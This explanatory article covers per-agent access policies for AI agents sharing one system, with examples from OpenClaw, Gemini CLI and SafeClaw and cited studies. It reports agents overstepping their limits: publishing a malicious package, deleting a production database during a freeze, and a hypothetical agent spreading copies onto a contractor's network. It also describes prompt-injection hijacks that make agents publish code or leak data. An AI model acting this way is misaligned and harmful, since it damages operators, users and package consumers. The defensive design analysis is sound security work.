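# Per-agent permissions: applying different policies to AI agents that share one system

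## Why agents that share one system need different permissions

Per-agent permissions are access rules that apply to one AI agent in a system and not to the others. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on a computer or an online service. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that searches a user's mailbox for recent emails about an event, retrieves them, summarises them and saves the summary to a file. Many operators now run several agents at once, on one machine or under one user account, and give them different work. One agent may need to read the open web, another to change source code, and a third to release software to the public. Whether one set of rules can serve all of them depends on what happens after a model outputs a tool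 call and before the action takes effect.

### From request to effect

The harness is the program around the model. It runs one or more agents, passes them messages and carries out their tool calls. Anthropic's glossary for its coding product, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to the glossary, the harness supplies the file access, command shell, permission checks and agent loop.

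Suppose a user asks a coding agent which files a folder contains. The harness sends the question to the model, which can only return text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that this text is either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running `ls` and reporting its output. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model returns a message without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for agents that developers build into their own applications.

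The system applies permissions after an agent calls a tool and before the call is executed. A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that determine which actions the system allows, which it denies and which it holds for a person's approval. An enforcement point is a place where the system checks a request against the policy and can block it. For the `ls` request, that might be a function in the harness that runs just before the command starts. If the policy denies the command, the model receives a refusal instead of the list of files. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) accordingly distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorized to do.

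An operator could instead train or instruct the model never to request forbidden actions. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security engineers don't rely on this alone because a model's refusals are probabilistic. If a model refuses correctly 99% of the time, attackers can search for the inputs on which it fails.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that the attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved content as a single stream of text, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands and which are data.

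The security project OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of leading risks for agentic applications. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that an injection does harm only if the agent has the authority to carry out the harmful action, and argues that the problem therefore lies in the design of permissions as well as in the model. Operators can limit what a model's requests do even when they cannot stop the model from following instructions on a hostile web page.

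### Three agents on one workstation

On a software developer's workstation, one harness might run three agents, all under the developer's user account. The research agent reads web pages and writes notes into a folder. The coding agent reads the notes and edits a source-code repository. The release agent reads the finished code and publishes it to a public package registry. To do so, it uses a publishing token, a secret string that the registry accepts as proof of the right to publish. *Per-Agent Isolation Pattern*, a page from the permission-software vendor SafeClaw, describes almost the same three agents.

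A common policy gives every agent the same permissions, so if the release agent may publish, every agent may publish. If R, C and L are the sets of actions that the research, coding and release agents need, then under the common policy each agent has permission for every action in R ∪ C ∪ L.

Now the research agent opens a web page about a software library, and a stranger has hidden instructions in the page. The hijacked agent requests a change to the repository, then requests publication. The enforcement point approves both because the policy allows them, and everyone who installs the next version of the package gets the stranger's code. The checks worked as written, but the policy was wrong to let an agent that reads web pages publish packages.

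If the research agent has its own policy, which allows only web reading and use of the notes folder, the same page still hijacks it. But the enforcement point blocks both the edit and the publication, so the agent can no longer publish software just by requesting it. It can still do some damage. It can write false notes, which the coding agent will later read, and it can leak the contents of the notes folder through the web addresses it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues record this second route in a real attack on the coding agent Devin.

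Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured the effect of a similar split. They collected 649 attacks, hidden in emails, that had all made a single agent misuse its ability to send messages. They then divided the work between a reader, which saw the emails but had no tool for sending, and a sender, which saw only the reader's summaries. Two of the 649 attacks got through. When they instead kept a single agent and had it reduce each email to a fixed set of fields, 92 got through. When they combined the split with fixed fields, none succeeded, but injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. The experiment is good evidence that taking a tool away from the exposed agent matters more than restructuring its input. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know of the split, because the emails were written with a single agent in mind and Cheng and Tsao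 did not test attacks designed to survive being summarised.

An agent can also misuse a permission without an attacker's involvement. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a Claude model under evaluation published a malicious package to a public registry after it encountered setup instructions that named a nonexistent dependency.

### Old principles and an access matrix

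The reasoning behind separate policies dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for systems that several people use at once. Three of these principles apply directly to the workstation.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. For example, if an unexpected package appears on the registry and only the release agent can publish, the developer can start by examining that agent.

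Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The source matters when the system applies three policies instead of one, because a request to publish may be legitimate from one agent and not from another. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions, since such a system might keep allowing a request after the permission for it has ended.

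Denial by default, which they called "fail-safe defaults", means that an agent can access nothing until a rule allows it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the developer forgets to grant the coding agent access to a folder it needs, the agent's work stops and the developer notices within minutes. If the developer instead allows everything by default and forgets to forbid one dangerous action, ordinary work continues, and an attacker may be the first to notice.

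These principles are harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent chooses its steps as it works, and that different ways of reaching the same goal may need different permissions. A single action may also affect several other tools and services. But operators often break the principles in ordinary ways. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agent products and cited a violation of least privilege in six.

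Lampson observed in *Protection* (1971) that designers had first built protection to keep one user's malice or error from harming another, and that the reasons for it applied just as strongly to programs. When three agents run as the same user on a workstation, the operating system treats their commands alike unless the developer separates them, for instance in containers.

Lampson described permissions as an access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context with its own set of powers, and each column for an object that needs protection. The entry in row *i* and column *j* lists the kinds of access that domain *i* has to object *j*. With one domain for each agent, the workstation's matrix looks like this:

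| | Public web | Notes folder | Source repository | Publishing token | Policy file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | read | read, write | | | |
| Coding agent | | read | read, write | | |
| Release agent | | | read | use | |

An empty cell means that access is denied. The last column is empty because no agent on this machine should read or change the rules that bind it. The matrix contains eight grants. A single shared policy would give every agent the union of the three rows, which is six grants each and eighteen in all. Ten of those would be permissions that the agent holding them doesn't need for its work. Lampson also gave each domain its own column, because one domain may have the right to call or control another. For agents, those columns would record which agents may start or instruct which others.

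### The containment argument

Put generally, the case for separate policies runs as follows. Suppose an attacker gains complete control over what one agent requests. Separate permissions will confine the resulting damage to what that agent's own rules allow, and the operator can live with damage of that size, provided that five premises hold:

1. The combined rules are those the operator intended. Most deployments have a shared baseline of rules for every agent and add agent-specific rules to it, and systems differ in how they merge the two into the agent's effective permissions.
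2. The system ties each request to the agent that made it.
3. Every effect passes a check that the agent can neither alter nor avoid.
4. No agent can borrow another agent's permissions.
5. Each agent's own permissions are few enough that the operator can tolerate their misuse.

Premises 1 to 4 limit an agent's damage to what its own row of the matrix permits. Premise 5 covers which permissions that row contains. A research agent with permission to publish could satisfy the first four premises and still publish a stranger's code.

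The argument's main strength is that it doesn't rely on the compromised agent's judgment. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this in a pipeline of four agents, where an Executor acts once a Validator has approved a task. They replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. With no authorization check, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. When it had to verify a signed token and consult an independent policy, it carried out none, even though the Validator was still compromised. The policy alone blocked every unsafe task even when the attacker held the signing secret, while the token alone blocked none in that case.

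That perfect score is partly due to the set-up, because the main policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. A list of permitted actions written by hand without the labels did equally well, but the same team wrote it. So the experiment shows that a check can still work after an agent's judgement has failed, but not how good a policy an ordinary operator would write.

Narrow permissions can also fail when an assumption behind them is wrong. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a case at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, involving an arrangement rather like the workstation. In December 2025 Cline set an agent to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and could therefore feed the agent instructions. The agent's workflow could read the repository but not change it, and the agent never had permission to publish. However,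 the workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials, so someone who hijacked the agent could reach those credentials through the cache. In February 2026 an unauthorized party used a compromised token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The alteration only installed an unrelated, harmless program, and Cline replaced the package after about eight hours.

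### When separate policies add nothing

Per-agent rules add nothing to a system with one agent, because the system's policy already applies only to that agent. The developer may do better to ask whether one agent should do all the work. Cheng and Tsao, for example, take a single agent that both reads strangers' emails and sends messages, and split it into two agents.

Identical copies that do the same work are the other exception, as SafeClaw, which sells separate policies, acknowledges. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and scores each participant in several coding systems on its ability to bring them about. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can reach alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two others, and 0 if it cannot help to reach the outcome. Its score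 is the average over the list. When OpenAI's Codex is set to ask the user for approval, the main agent can reach 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. An agent that the main agent starts gets the same score.

Chen and colleagues use the term authority replication for adding an agent with the same authority as an existing one, so that no outcome requires more participants than before. If ten such agents split one job over the same files, their ten policies would repeat one another, and each would be another file to keep up to date. Separate policies are more useful when the agents have different jobs. In the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI, for example, a helper called Investigator scores 0.115, while the main agent scores 0.527.

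Two agents that run the same model with the same tools may still need different permissions. If one reads a company's internal documents and the other reads the open web, a shared policy lets anyone who hijacks the web-reading agent reach the documents too.

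## What counts as one agent when permissions are assigned

The workstation's access matrix had one row each for the research agent, the coding agent and the release agent, but these names were ambiguous. "The research agent" could mean an entry in a settings file, a program running from that entry, or one conversation with that program. The operator has to attach each rule to one of these, and the choice determines which requests the rule covers.

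The model is too coarse a unit for assigning permissions. All three agents on the workstation could run the same model, so a rule attached to it would give them the same permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the trained model from the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person delegates.

### Six possible units

A named role is an entry in the harness's settings that gives one kind of agent its instructions and tools. For example, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a read-only research subagent (an agent that another agent starts) and an implementation subagent that can edit. A running instance is one execution of a role. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model together with their state, memory and interaction history, so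 two copies started from the same settings are two instances.

A conversation session is one continuing exchange and its stored history. OpenClaw, a program that runs agents and connects them to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, assigns every incoming message to a session. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, each group chat has its own session and each run of a scheduled job gets a new one, while all direct messages to an agent share one session by default.

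A task is one assignment, such as fixing a particular bug. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that gives each task a stable identifier and a lease. The lease records which worker program holds the task and when that claim expires. Before a protected tool runs, the system checks the caller, the requested tool, the task's scope and the lease.

A user-agent pair is an agent acting for a particular person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a version in which the agent's identity comes from that person's session. Finally, an operator can attach permissions to a sandbox, because programs inside it can reach only the files and networks the operator exposes.

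| Unit | What it distinguishes | What it lumps together |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Kinds of work | Every copy, user and task of that role |
| Running instance | Copies of one role | All the users and tasks that one copy serves |
| Session | Conversations | Everyone who writes in a conversation, and every task they raise there |
| Task | Assignments | The successive agents that work on one assignment |
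| User-agent pair | The people an agent serves | All the tasks the agent does for one person |
| Sandbox | Places where code runs | Every agent and program inside |

### Hard cases

Suppose the developer starts ten copies of the coding agent to work through a list of bugs. One role rule can cover all ten, but if one copy deletes a folder, the developer wants to find and stop that copy without stopping the other nine. The log therefore needs an identifier for each instance, even if the policy doesn't use it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes such identifiers and points out that they could also link subagents to the agent that created them.

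Counting agents is harder when the purpose is to decide who should answer for harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies, together with other companies' agents, end up using a defence contractor's network without authorization. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. A permission system doesn't need thick identification, because it only has to find the rules that apply to a request. It can apply the same rules to ten copies without settling whether they are one agent or ten.

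Limits on quantity are an exception. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is authorized to buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. The limit has to apply to the task as a whole. The system also has to check and reserve the remaining quantity in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

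An agent may also serve two people with different rights. Suppose Alice may read the payroll files and Bob may not, and both write to the same office assistant. If the assistant's role permits payroll access, Bob can get the figures by asking, but if the role forbids it, Alice can't do her work. Separate sessions keep Alice's messages out of Bob's conversation (OpenClaw warns that its default setting does not do this), but the agent still has the same tools in both. The rule has to depend on the user-agent pair, so that the user's rights and the agent's rights both limit each request.

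OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* describes a form of this for sandboxes. An operator can require a sandbox for everyone with a certain user role. Different guests of one agent then get separate environments and workspaces, regardless of the agent's own settings.

Suppose the developer asks the coding agent to fix a login bug and then, in the same conversation, to update the documentation. The role, instance, session and sandbox all stay the same, so the agent keeps any access it received for the login code. A task rule can revoke that access if something marks where one task ends. *AZOWL AgentOps* marks this by storing tasks as separate records in its workflow. In a chat, the system has to infer from the user's text that the task has changed.

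Some harnesses can start an agent as a fork, which is a copy that begins with its parent's conversation. Under Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, a fork receives the parent's history, instructions and tool definitions, which saves money because the model's provider can reuse its processing of the shared text. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* would count the fork as a new instance, with its own identifier and a record of its parent. That helps with tracing, but the fork still has what its parent read, which could include an attacker's instructions from a hostile web page or the contents of a payroll file that the fork's own policy denies it access to. The operator can still take away the tools that the fork might misuse.

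A subagent's role name may not indicate whether it has inherited anything. Anthropic starts each subagent with a fresh conversation unless the subagent is a fork. When OpenClaw forks a subagent, it copies the parent's current conversation only if that conversation is below a fixed cap, currently 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Above the cap, the subagent starts without it. So the same request can produce a subagent that has seen the payroll file or one that hasn't, depending on the length of the parent's conversation.

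A restart raises the opposite problem, because a new process continues old work. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can outlive its conversation, its process and even its model, as long as its identity, memory and code persist. On that view a restarted agent is the same agent, but it should not necessarily get its old permissions back. After a restart, OpenClaw asks interrupted agents to resume their work under the session owner's current authority, narrowed by the session's current tool policy. Saved records of earlier authority grant no permissions, and the session does not resume if the owner has lost access.

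### OpenClaw's "non-main" setting

An operator setting OpenClaw's sandbox mode can easily have one unit in mind while the software checks another. By default, the mode is `off`, and OpenClaw runs its agents' tools directly on the host computer. The operator can change the mode to `all`, which puts every session in a sandbox, or to `non-main`.

OpenClaw's `non-main` sandbox setting checks the session key, which is the label of the conversation, and ignores the agent identifier. Every agent has its own main session. For an agent called `public`, that session's key is `agent:public:main`. OpenClaw's examples also use the name `main` for the owner's personal agent, so `non-main` looks like an instruction to sandbox every other agent. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* lists this reading as a common pitfall.

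Suppose an operator runs `main` for private use and `public` to answer strangers, and sets `non-main` for both. Each agent then runs on the host in its own main session and in a sandbox everywhere else, although the operator expects `main` to run on the host and `public` to run in a sandbox. Direct messages go to the main session by default, so a stranger who writes privately to `public` reaches an agent whose commands run on the host. `main` runs in a sandbox whenever it answers in a group chat.

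The warning on the page addresses the less dangerous of these surprises by telling operators to set the mode to `off` for an agent that should never run in a sandbox. An exposed agent needs the opposite setting, `all`, which one of the page's examples uses for `public`.

With a single agent, the session is a reasonable unit. The owner's private chat runs on the host, and group chats, where other people can write, run in a sandbox. Strangers' text can still cross that boundary, because under the default settings the main session watches group conversations and, according to OpenClaw, the agent can read them from there. Another setting moves groups into the main session, and therefore out of the sandbox. In all of these cases the software behaves as documented, but the containment argument fails at its first premise, that the combined rules are those the operator intended.

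### Identity, task, purpose or environment

Writers on agent security disagree about which unit should come first, and several of them work for companies that sell security products.

The case for identity starts with accountability. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data-security vendor Immuta, first wants to know which identity an agent operates under and whether it is the agent's own or the user's. If a log shows only that a service account read sensitive data, investigators can't tell who authorized the access or why. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Roles are also easy to review, because a developer can read the permissions of three roles in an afternoon and those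 permissions will be the same next week, whereas new tasks arrive all day.

But Scott also points out that an agent can prove who it is and still have no good reason to see the data it requests. tianpan.co's *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a role gradually expands toward covering everything the agent has ever needed. A defender of identity-based permissions can reply that the role is only meant to set an outer limit, and that nothing an agent reads can change a fixed limit.

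Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much tighter permissions can be when they are limited by task as well as by department. The study used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible fifteen. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all fifteen scored 31. On the 100 tasks set aside for testing, limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut the average score to 22.35, which is 27.9% below 31. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions each task needed from its description cut the average to 4.85, which is 84.4% below 31.

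The larger figure overstates the benefit because it counts permissions the system wrongly removed. With both limits in place, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep that share below 10%, and no version of the classifier did. An attacker who can alter a task's description can also get extra permissions, because the classifier grants whatever the altered description appears to require.

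A deeper objection is that a task doesn't determine which permissions an agent needs, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, there can be different routes to the same goal. An assistant preparing a report might process the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans finish the report, but only the second requires permission to disclose the records.

Advocates of task permissions have partial answers. In Noyan's system the department's limit still applies, so an agent can't use an altered description to get anything beyond it. An agent that lacks a permission can ask a person, but at Noyan's error rate that would interrupt someone in nearly one task in four. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for a plan that fits the permissions it has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

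Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, a vendor in this market, argues in *The role of intent in securing AI agents* for attaching permissions to a declared purpose. Apelblat's reasoning is that reviewers can't make sense of thousands of low-level permissions but can judge whether an agent should be doing a certain class of work. Apelblat's example is a pair of agents that use the same cloud services, one to observe and one to make changes, but ordinary read and write permissions would separate those two. *Agent Identity Security*, a blog post that promotes the vendor Permit.io's products, gives a better example. An agent preparing a summary for a customer's renewal and an agent exporting customer contacts in bulk might both read the same records, so only their purposes would distinguish them.

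A hijacked agent could claim an approved purpose, so designers have had to decide whose statement of purpose to trust. Muruaga has whoever starts the session declare the purpose in advance. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives the trusted purpose from the organization, the agent's role and its developer, and checks the user's request against it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) relies on the user's current request instead, turning it into a short-lived certificate that can only narrow the set of tools the agent already has.

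Muruaga tested declared purposes by inserting the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a fully compromised model. Checking calls against the purpose cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The full system, which adds other checks, lowered the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A declaration contains a sentence stating the objective, plus lists of permitted resources, permitted types of action and forbidden resources. The software matches requests against the lists, so in practice an enforced purpose is much like a set of task permissions.

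The post on tianpan.co treats the environment as the real permission model and calls identity "incidental". It starts with a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a change freeze. The agent was authorized to run every command it used. According to the post, the fixes that mattered were separate development and production databases and a planning-only mode. The worst an agent can do depends on what it can reach from its environment. The environment also constrains programs the agent starts, which a check on tool calls may miss.

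A sandbox, however, applies the same restrictions to everything inside it. If an OpenClaw operator chooses the `shared` scope, all sandboxed sessions use one container, and OpenClaw ignores any container settings made for a particular agent. A container also can't control what happens at a remote service. If the release agent's container can reach the package registry and holds the publishing token, the container doesn't restrict which package the agent publishes. tianpan.co proposes giving each task a credential that lasts for minutes and covers only that task's resources. That would help, but it still depends on identity, because the service that issues the credential has to identify the task requesting it and determine what that task may access.

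### Using the units together

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to merge. Access control sets limits that apply to every task, such as a $500 cap on any transaction. Authorization, in the paper's narrower sense, concerns whether the agent is doing exactly what the user asked. An agent that buys the wrong $40 item stays under the cap but doesn't do what the user asked, so a system may need both checks.

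The simplest way to combine units is to allow an action only if the rules for every unit allow it. If P(role), P(task) and P(sandbox) are the sets of actions that each permits, the agent may take only the actions in P(role) ∩ P(task) ∩ P(sandbox). Adding a unit can then only remove permissions, so altering the task description cannot give the agent a permission that its role lacks. Mistaken denials also accumulate, because each added unit can block an action that the task needs. In Noyan's test, the classifier alone removed a needed permission in 21% of the tasks, and adding the department limit raised this to 23%.

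It is usually practical to start with the role, because the harness's settings already name it. In OpenClaw, for example, an agent identifier such as `public` refers to a role. The operator can add another unit where one role covers cases that need different permissions. On the workstation, the coding agent's role lets it read the notes and edit the repository. A task rule could limit it to the login code while it fixes the login bug, and a container could hide the rest of the developer's files. The office assistant that serves Alice and Bob also needs a rule for each user-agent pair.

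*Agent Identity Security* proposes that every action carry a signed record naming the running program, the user, the customer account, the session, the task, the permitted tools, the purpose and an expiry time. A company whose agents serve many customers may need all of these fields. If one developer runs three agents, the user and customer account would be the same in every record, and someone would still have to write a task and a purpose for each job.

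## How rules for one agent combine with rules for all

After an operator chooses the unit a rule applies to, such as a role, the system must merge that rule with the baseline for all agents. The containment argument's first premise is that the merged rules are the ones the operator intended. Products merge rules differently, so two operators who write identical lists can give their agents different permissions.

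Suppose the agents on the workstation can read files, write files, run commands and send data to outside services. The shared baseline has an allow list, {read, write, run, send}, and a deny list, {send}, which the developer added in case a hijacked agent tried to leak files. The release agent has its own allow list, {read, run, send}, and no deny list, because it doesn't need to write files but does need to send packages to publish them.

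These lists leave it unclear whether the release agent may send. The developer may have meant the agent's list as an exception to the denial, or may have written the list first and forgotten it. The software has no way to distinguish these cases, so its designers have to choose one answer for every such conflict.

### Replacement

Under replacement, a value set for one agent displaces the shared value. The software looks for the agent's own setting and uses the shared one only if it finds none. If the whole policy counts as one setting, then for an agent with its own policy:

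effective = agent allow − agent deny

The minus sign removes the members of the second set from the first. The release agent's deny list is empty, so it may read, run and send, and the shared denial is not applied. Calute, an agent framework, gives an agent's own tool policy precedence over the global one in this way.

The result changes if the software replaces one list at a time. The release agent's allow list then replaces the shared allow list, but the agent still inherits the shared deny list, which leaves {read, run}. Suppose the developer then gives the agent its own deny list containing only `write`, as a precaution. That list replaces the shared one, so an edit meant to restrict the agent lets it send again.

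In OpenClaw, an agent's own sandbox settings replace the shared ones. If the shared mode is `all` and the coding agent's entry has `off`, the coding agent's tools run on the host computer. The same rule applies to workspace access, which controls whether the sandbox can see and write to the agent's working folder. However, an agent's entry can't turn off a sandbox required for a user's role. If OpenClaw can't set up that sandbox, it won't run any commands, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*.

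Replacing the shared rule with an agent's own works well for settings such as a folder path, since two paths can't be usefully combined. It works badly for prohibitions, because an agent with its own list doesn't get later changes to the shared one. If the developer learns that a tool is dangerous and adds it to the shared deny list, an agent whose own policy allows that tool can still use it.

### Intersection

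Intersection, which can combine the rules for a role and a task, can also combine the shared rules with the agent's own:

effective = (shared allow ∩ agent allow) − (shared deny ∪ agent deny)

Only read, run and send appear on both allow lists. The deny lists contain only send, so the release agent is left with {read, run}. Whatever the developer writes for that agent, its permissions stay within the shared allow list minus the shared deny list, which here is {read, write, run}. A reviewer can therefore find the outer limit for every agent by reading only the shared lists.

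OpenClaw uses this method for tools, in a filter with eight steps. Each step can remove tools from the set that the previous steps left:

1. The tool profile, a named starting set such as `coding` or `messaging`.
2. The tool profile for the model's provider, or for one particular model.
3. The shared allow and deny lists.
4. The shared lists for the provider.
5. The agent's own allow and deny lists.
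6. The agent's own lists for the provider.
7. The sandbox's lists, if the session runs in a sandbox.
8. The lists for subagents, if the agent is one.

The provider steps let an operator give an agent fewer tools when it runs on a particular company's model. In the workstation case, if the profile includes all four kinds of tool, step 3 removes `send` and step 5 removes `write`. The release agent's list contains `send`, but a later step can't restore a tool that an earlier step removed.

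An agent's own setting replaces the shared one in two steps, the profile in step 1 and the sandbox list in step 7. If a developer relies on a shared `messaging` profile to keep agents away from the shell, the restriction doesn't apply to an agent with its own `coding` profile, because that agent starts from a different set of tools. A denial in step 3 would still block that agent from the shell. The replacement in step 7 is less dangerous, because it can bring back only tools that the shared sandbox list removed.

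One of OpenClaw's examples is hard to reconcile with the filter. A support agent has the `messaging` profile and an allow list containing only `slack`. Under intersection, the agent should keep only the tools common to both, yet OpenClaw describes the result as the messaging tools plus Slack. OpenClaw also has a separate setting, `alsoAllow`, for adding tools. OpenClaw logs which setting removed which tools, so an operator in doubt can check there.

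If an allow list leaves an agent with no tools, for instance because the only tool it names belongs to a disabled plugin, OpenClaw stops before sending anything to the model.

The filter compares tool names and doesn't examine what the tools do. The release agent's result, {read, run}, doesn't include `write`, but a shell command can still write a file, or upload one if the machine has network access. OpenClaw warns that denying its file-editing tools doesn't make an agent read-only while the shell is available. The operator has to deny the shell as well, or use a control outside the agent to restrict which files the shell can reach.

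### Checking settings against a stricter policy

OpenClaw also has a policy file in which an operator writes requirements that the settings must meet. *Agent-scoped policy overlays*, an OpenClaw design note from May 2026, introduced requirements for named agents in addition to those for all agents. An overlay lists the agents it covers and can only tighten the shared policy. If the shared policy and the overlay both have an allow list, both lists must permit the agent's setting.

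In the design note's example, the shared policy allows shell commands to run in a sandbox or on a node, which is another machine connected to OpenClaw. The overlay for the release agent allows only a sandbox. If the release agent's settings send its commands to a node, the check fails, but another agent with the same settings passes.

The method has stayed the same since May, but overlays now cover more settings. The note limited them to tools and workspace access. OpenClaw's *Scoped policy overlays* adds sandboxes, approval of shell commands, and whether OpenClaw may index old conversations into an agent's memory. An agent can appear in several overlays, but if two govern the same field, OpenClaw rejects a later value that is weaker. A second allow list must be a subset of the first, and a second deny list must be a superset.

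Overlays can catch the sandbox problem described above. In one of OpenClaw's examples, the shared policy accepts the modes `all` and `non-main`, and the release agent's overlay accepts only `all`. Setting the release agent to `off` violates both requirements, while setting it to `non-main` violates only the overlay. Leaving the mode unset also produces a report, because a missing mode counts as `off` according to OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference*.

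According to OpenClaw, its policy file checks the configuration and reports where the settings depart from the requirements, but doesn't block tool calls or change how agents run. A release agent set to `off` keeps running on the host until someone acts on the report. Overlays are therefore a way to test whether the first premise holds, while the tool filter and sandbox settings enforce the restrictions.

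### Numeric priority

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, ranks its rules by number. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would move individual users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June 2026, while companies with enterprise licences and users with paid API keys could stay on Gemini CLI.

Each rule in Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* has conditions, a priority and a decision to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. A condition can be the tool's name or a pattern in its arguments. The optional `subagent` field restricts a rule to calls from one named subagent, and a rule without that field applies to every agent. When an agent calls a tool, the engine applies the matching rule with the highest priority.

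The rule's author chooses a number from 0 to 999, and the engine adds a base that depends on where the rule came from:

final priority = tier base + (chosen number ÷ 1000)

The base priority is 1 for Gemini CLI's built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the current project (a tier that currently doesn't work), 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. Some examples in the documentation use older bases and give a user's rule 3.100 instead of the current 4.100. An earlier version of Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* put users at 2 and administrators at 3, but administrators outrank users in all these numberings.

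With the release agent running as a subagent, the developer could write the workstation case as three rules in the user tier:

| Rule | Applies to | Chosen number | Final priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow read, write, run, send | every agent | 50 | 4.050 |
| Deny send | every agent | 100 | 4.100 |
| Allow read, run, send | release agent | 200 | 4.200 |

When the coding agent tries to send, the first two rules match, and the denial wins because 4.100 is higher than 4.050. When the release agent tries, all three rules match, and its agent-specific permission overrides the shared denial because 4.200 is the highest value.

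The release agent can also write. Its own rule doesn't mention writing, so the only match is the shared permission at 4.050. Under intersection, leaving `write` out of the agent's allow list removed the permission, but here the list can only add permissions. The release agent gets all four actions, more than under replacement or intersection, and the developer would need a fourth rule to stop it from writing.

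Suppose an administrator denies `send` with the lowest possible number, 0, giving the rule a final priority of 5.000. A user's rule can reach 4.999 at most, so the denial overrides the release agent's permission however high the developer sets it, and the agent is left with {read, write, run}. Only someone who can write administrator rules can make an exception, for example by adding an allow rule for the release agent at 5.010.

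Within a tier, changing one rule's priority can unintentionally override another rule. Gemini CLI combines all the policy files in the user's folder, so someone writing one file may not know which priorities another file uses. If the developer raises the priority of the shared denial from 100 to 300, the release agent loses its exception, even though the rule that grants it hasn't changed.

An operator who relies on such an exception should also test it with the subagent itself. When a deny rule covers a tool regardless of its arguments, Gemini CLI hides the tool from the model, which is then unlikely to call it.

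### A separate policy file for each agent

Each request to SafeClaw includes an agent's name, and SafeClaw loads only that agent's policy file, so it doesn't merge policies. It reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, it denies the request.

A shared denial applies to an agent only if the developer has copied it into that agent's file. Without a copy, a release agent whose file allows reading, running and sending may do all three. SafeClaw uses the first rule that matches, so a copied denial of sending blocks the release agent only if it comes before the rule that allows sending.

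With a separate policy file for each agent, a reviewer can read one file and know what that agent may do, and a change to the release agent's file can't affect the coding agent. SafeClaw acknowledges two drawbacks, which are having a file for every agent and duplicating any rules the agents share. With ten agents and five shared denials, the developer has fifty copies to keep consistent. With denial by default, a forgotten copy matters only where another rule in the file allows the action, as a broad permission such as "run any command" would. A script that writes the shared denials at the top of every file would remove most of the manual work.

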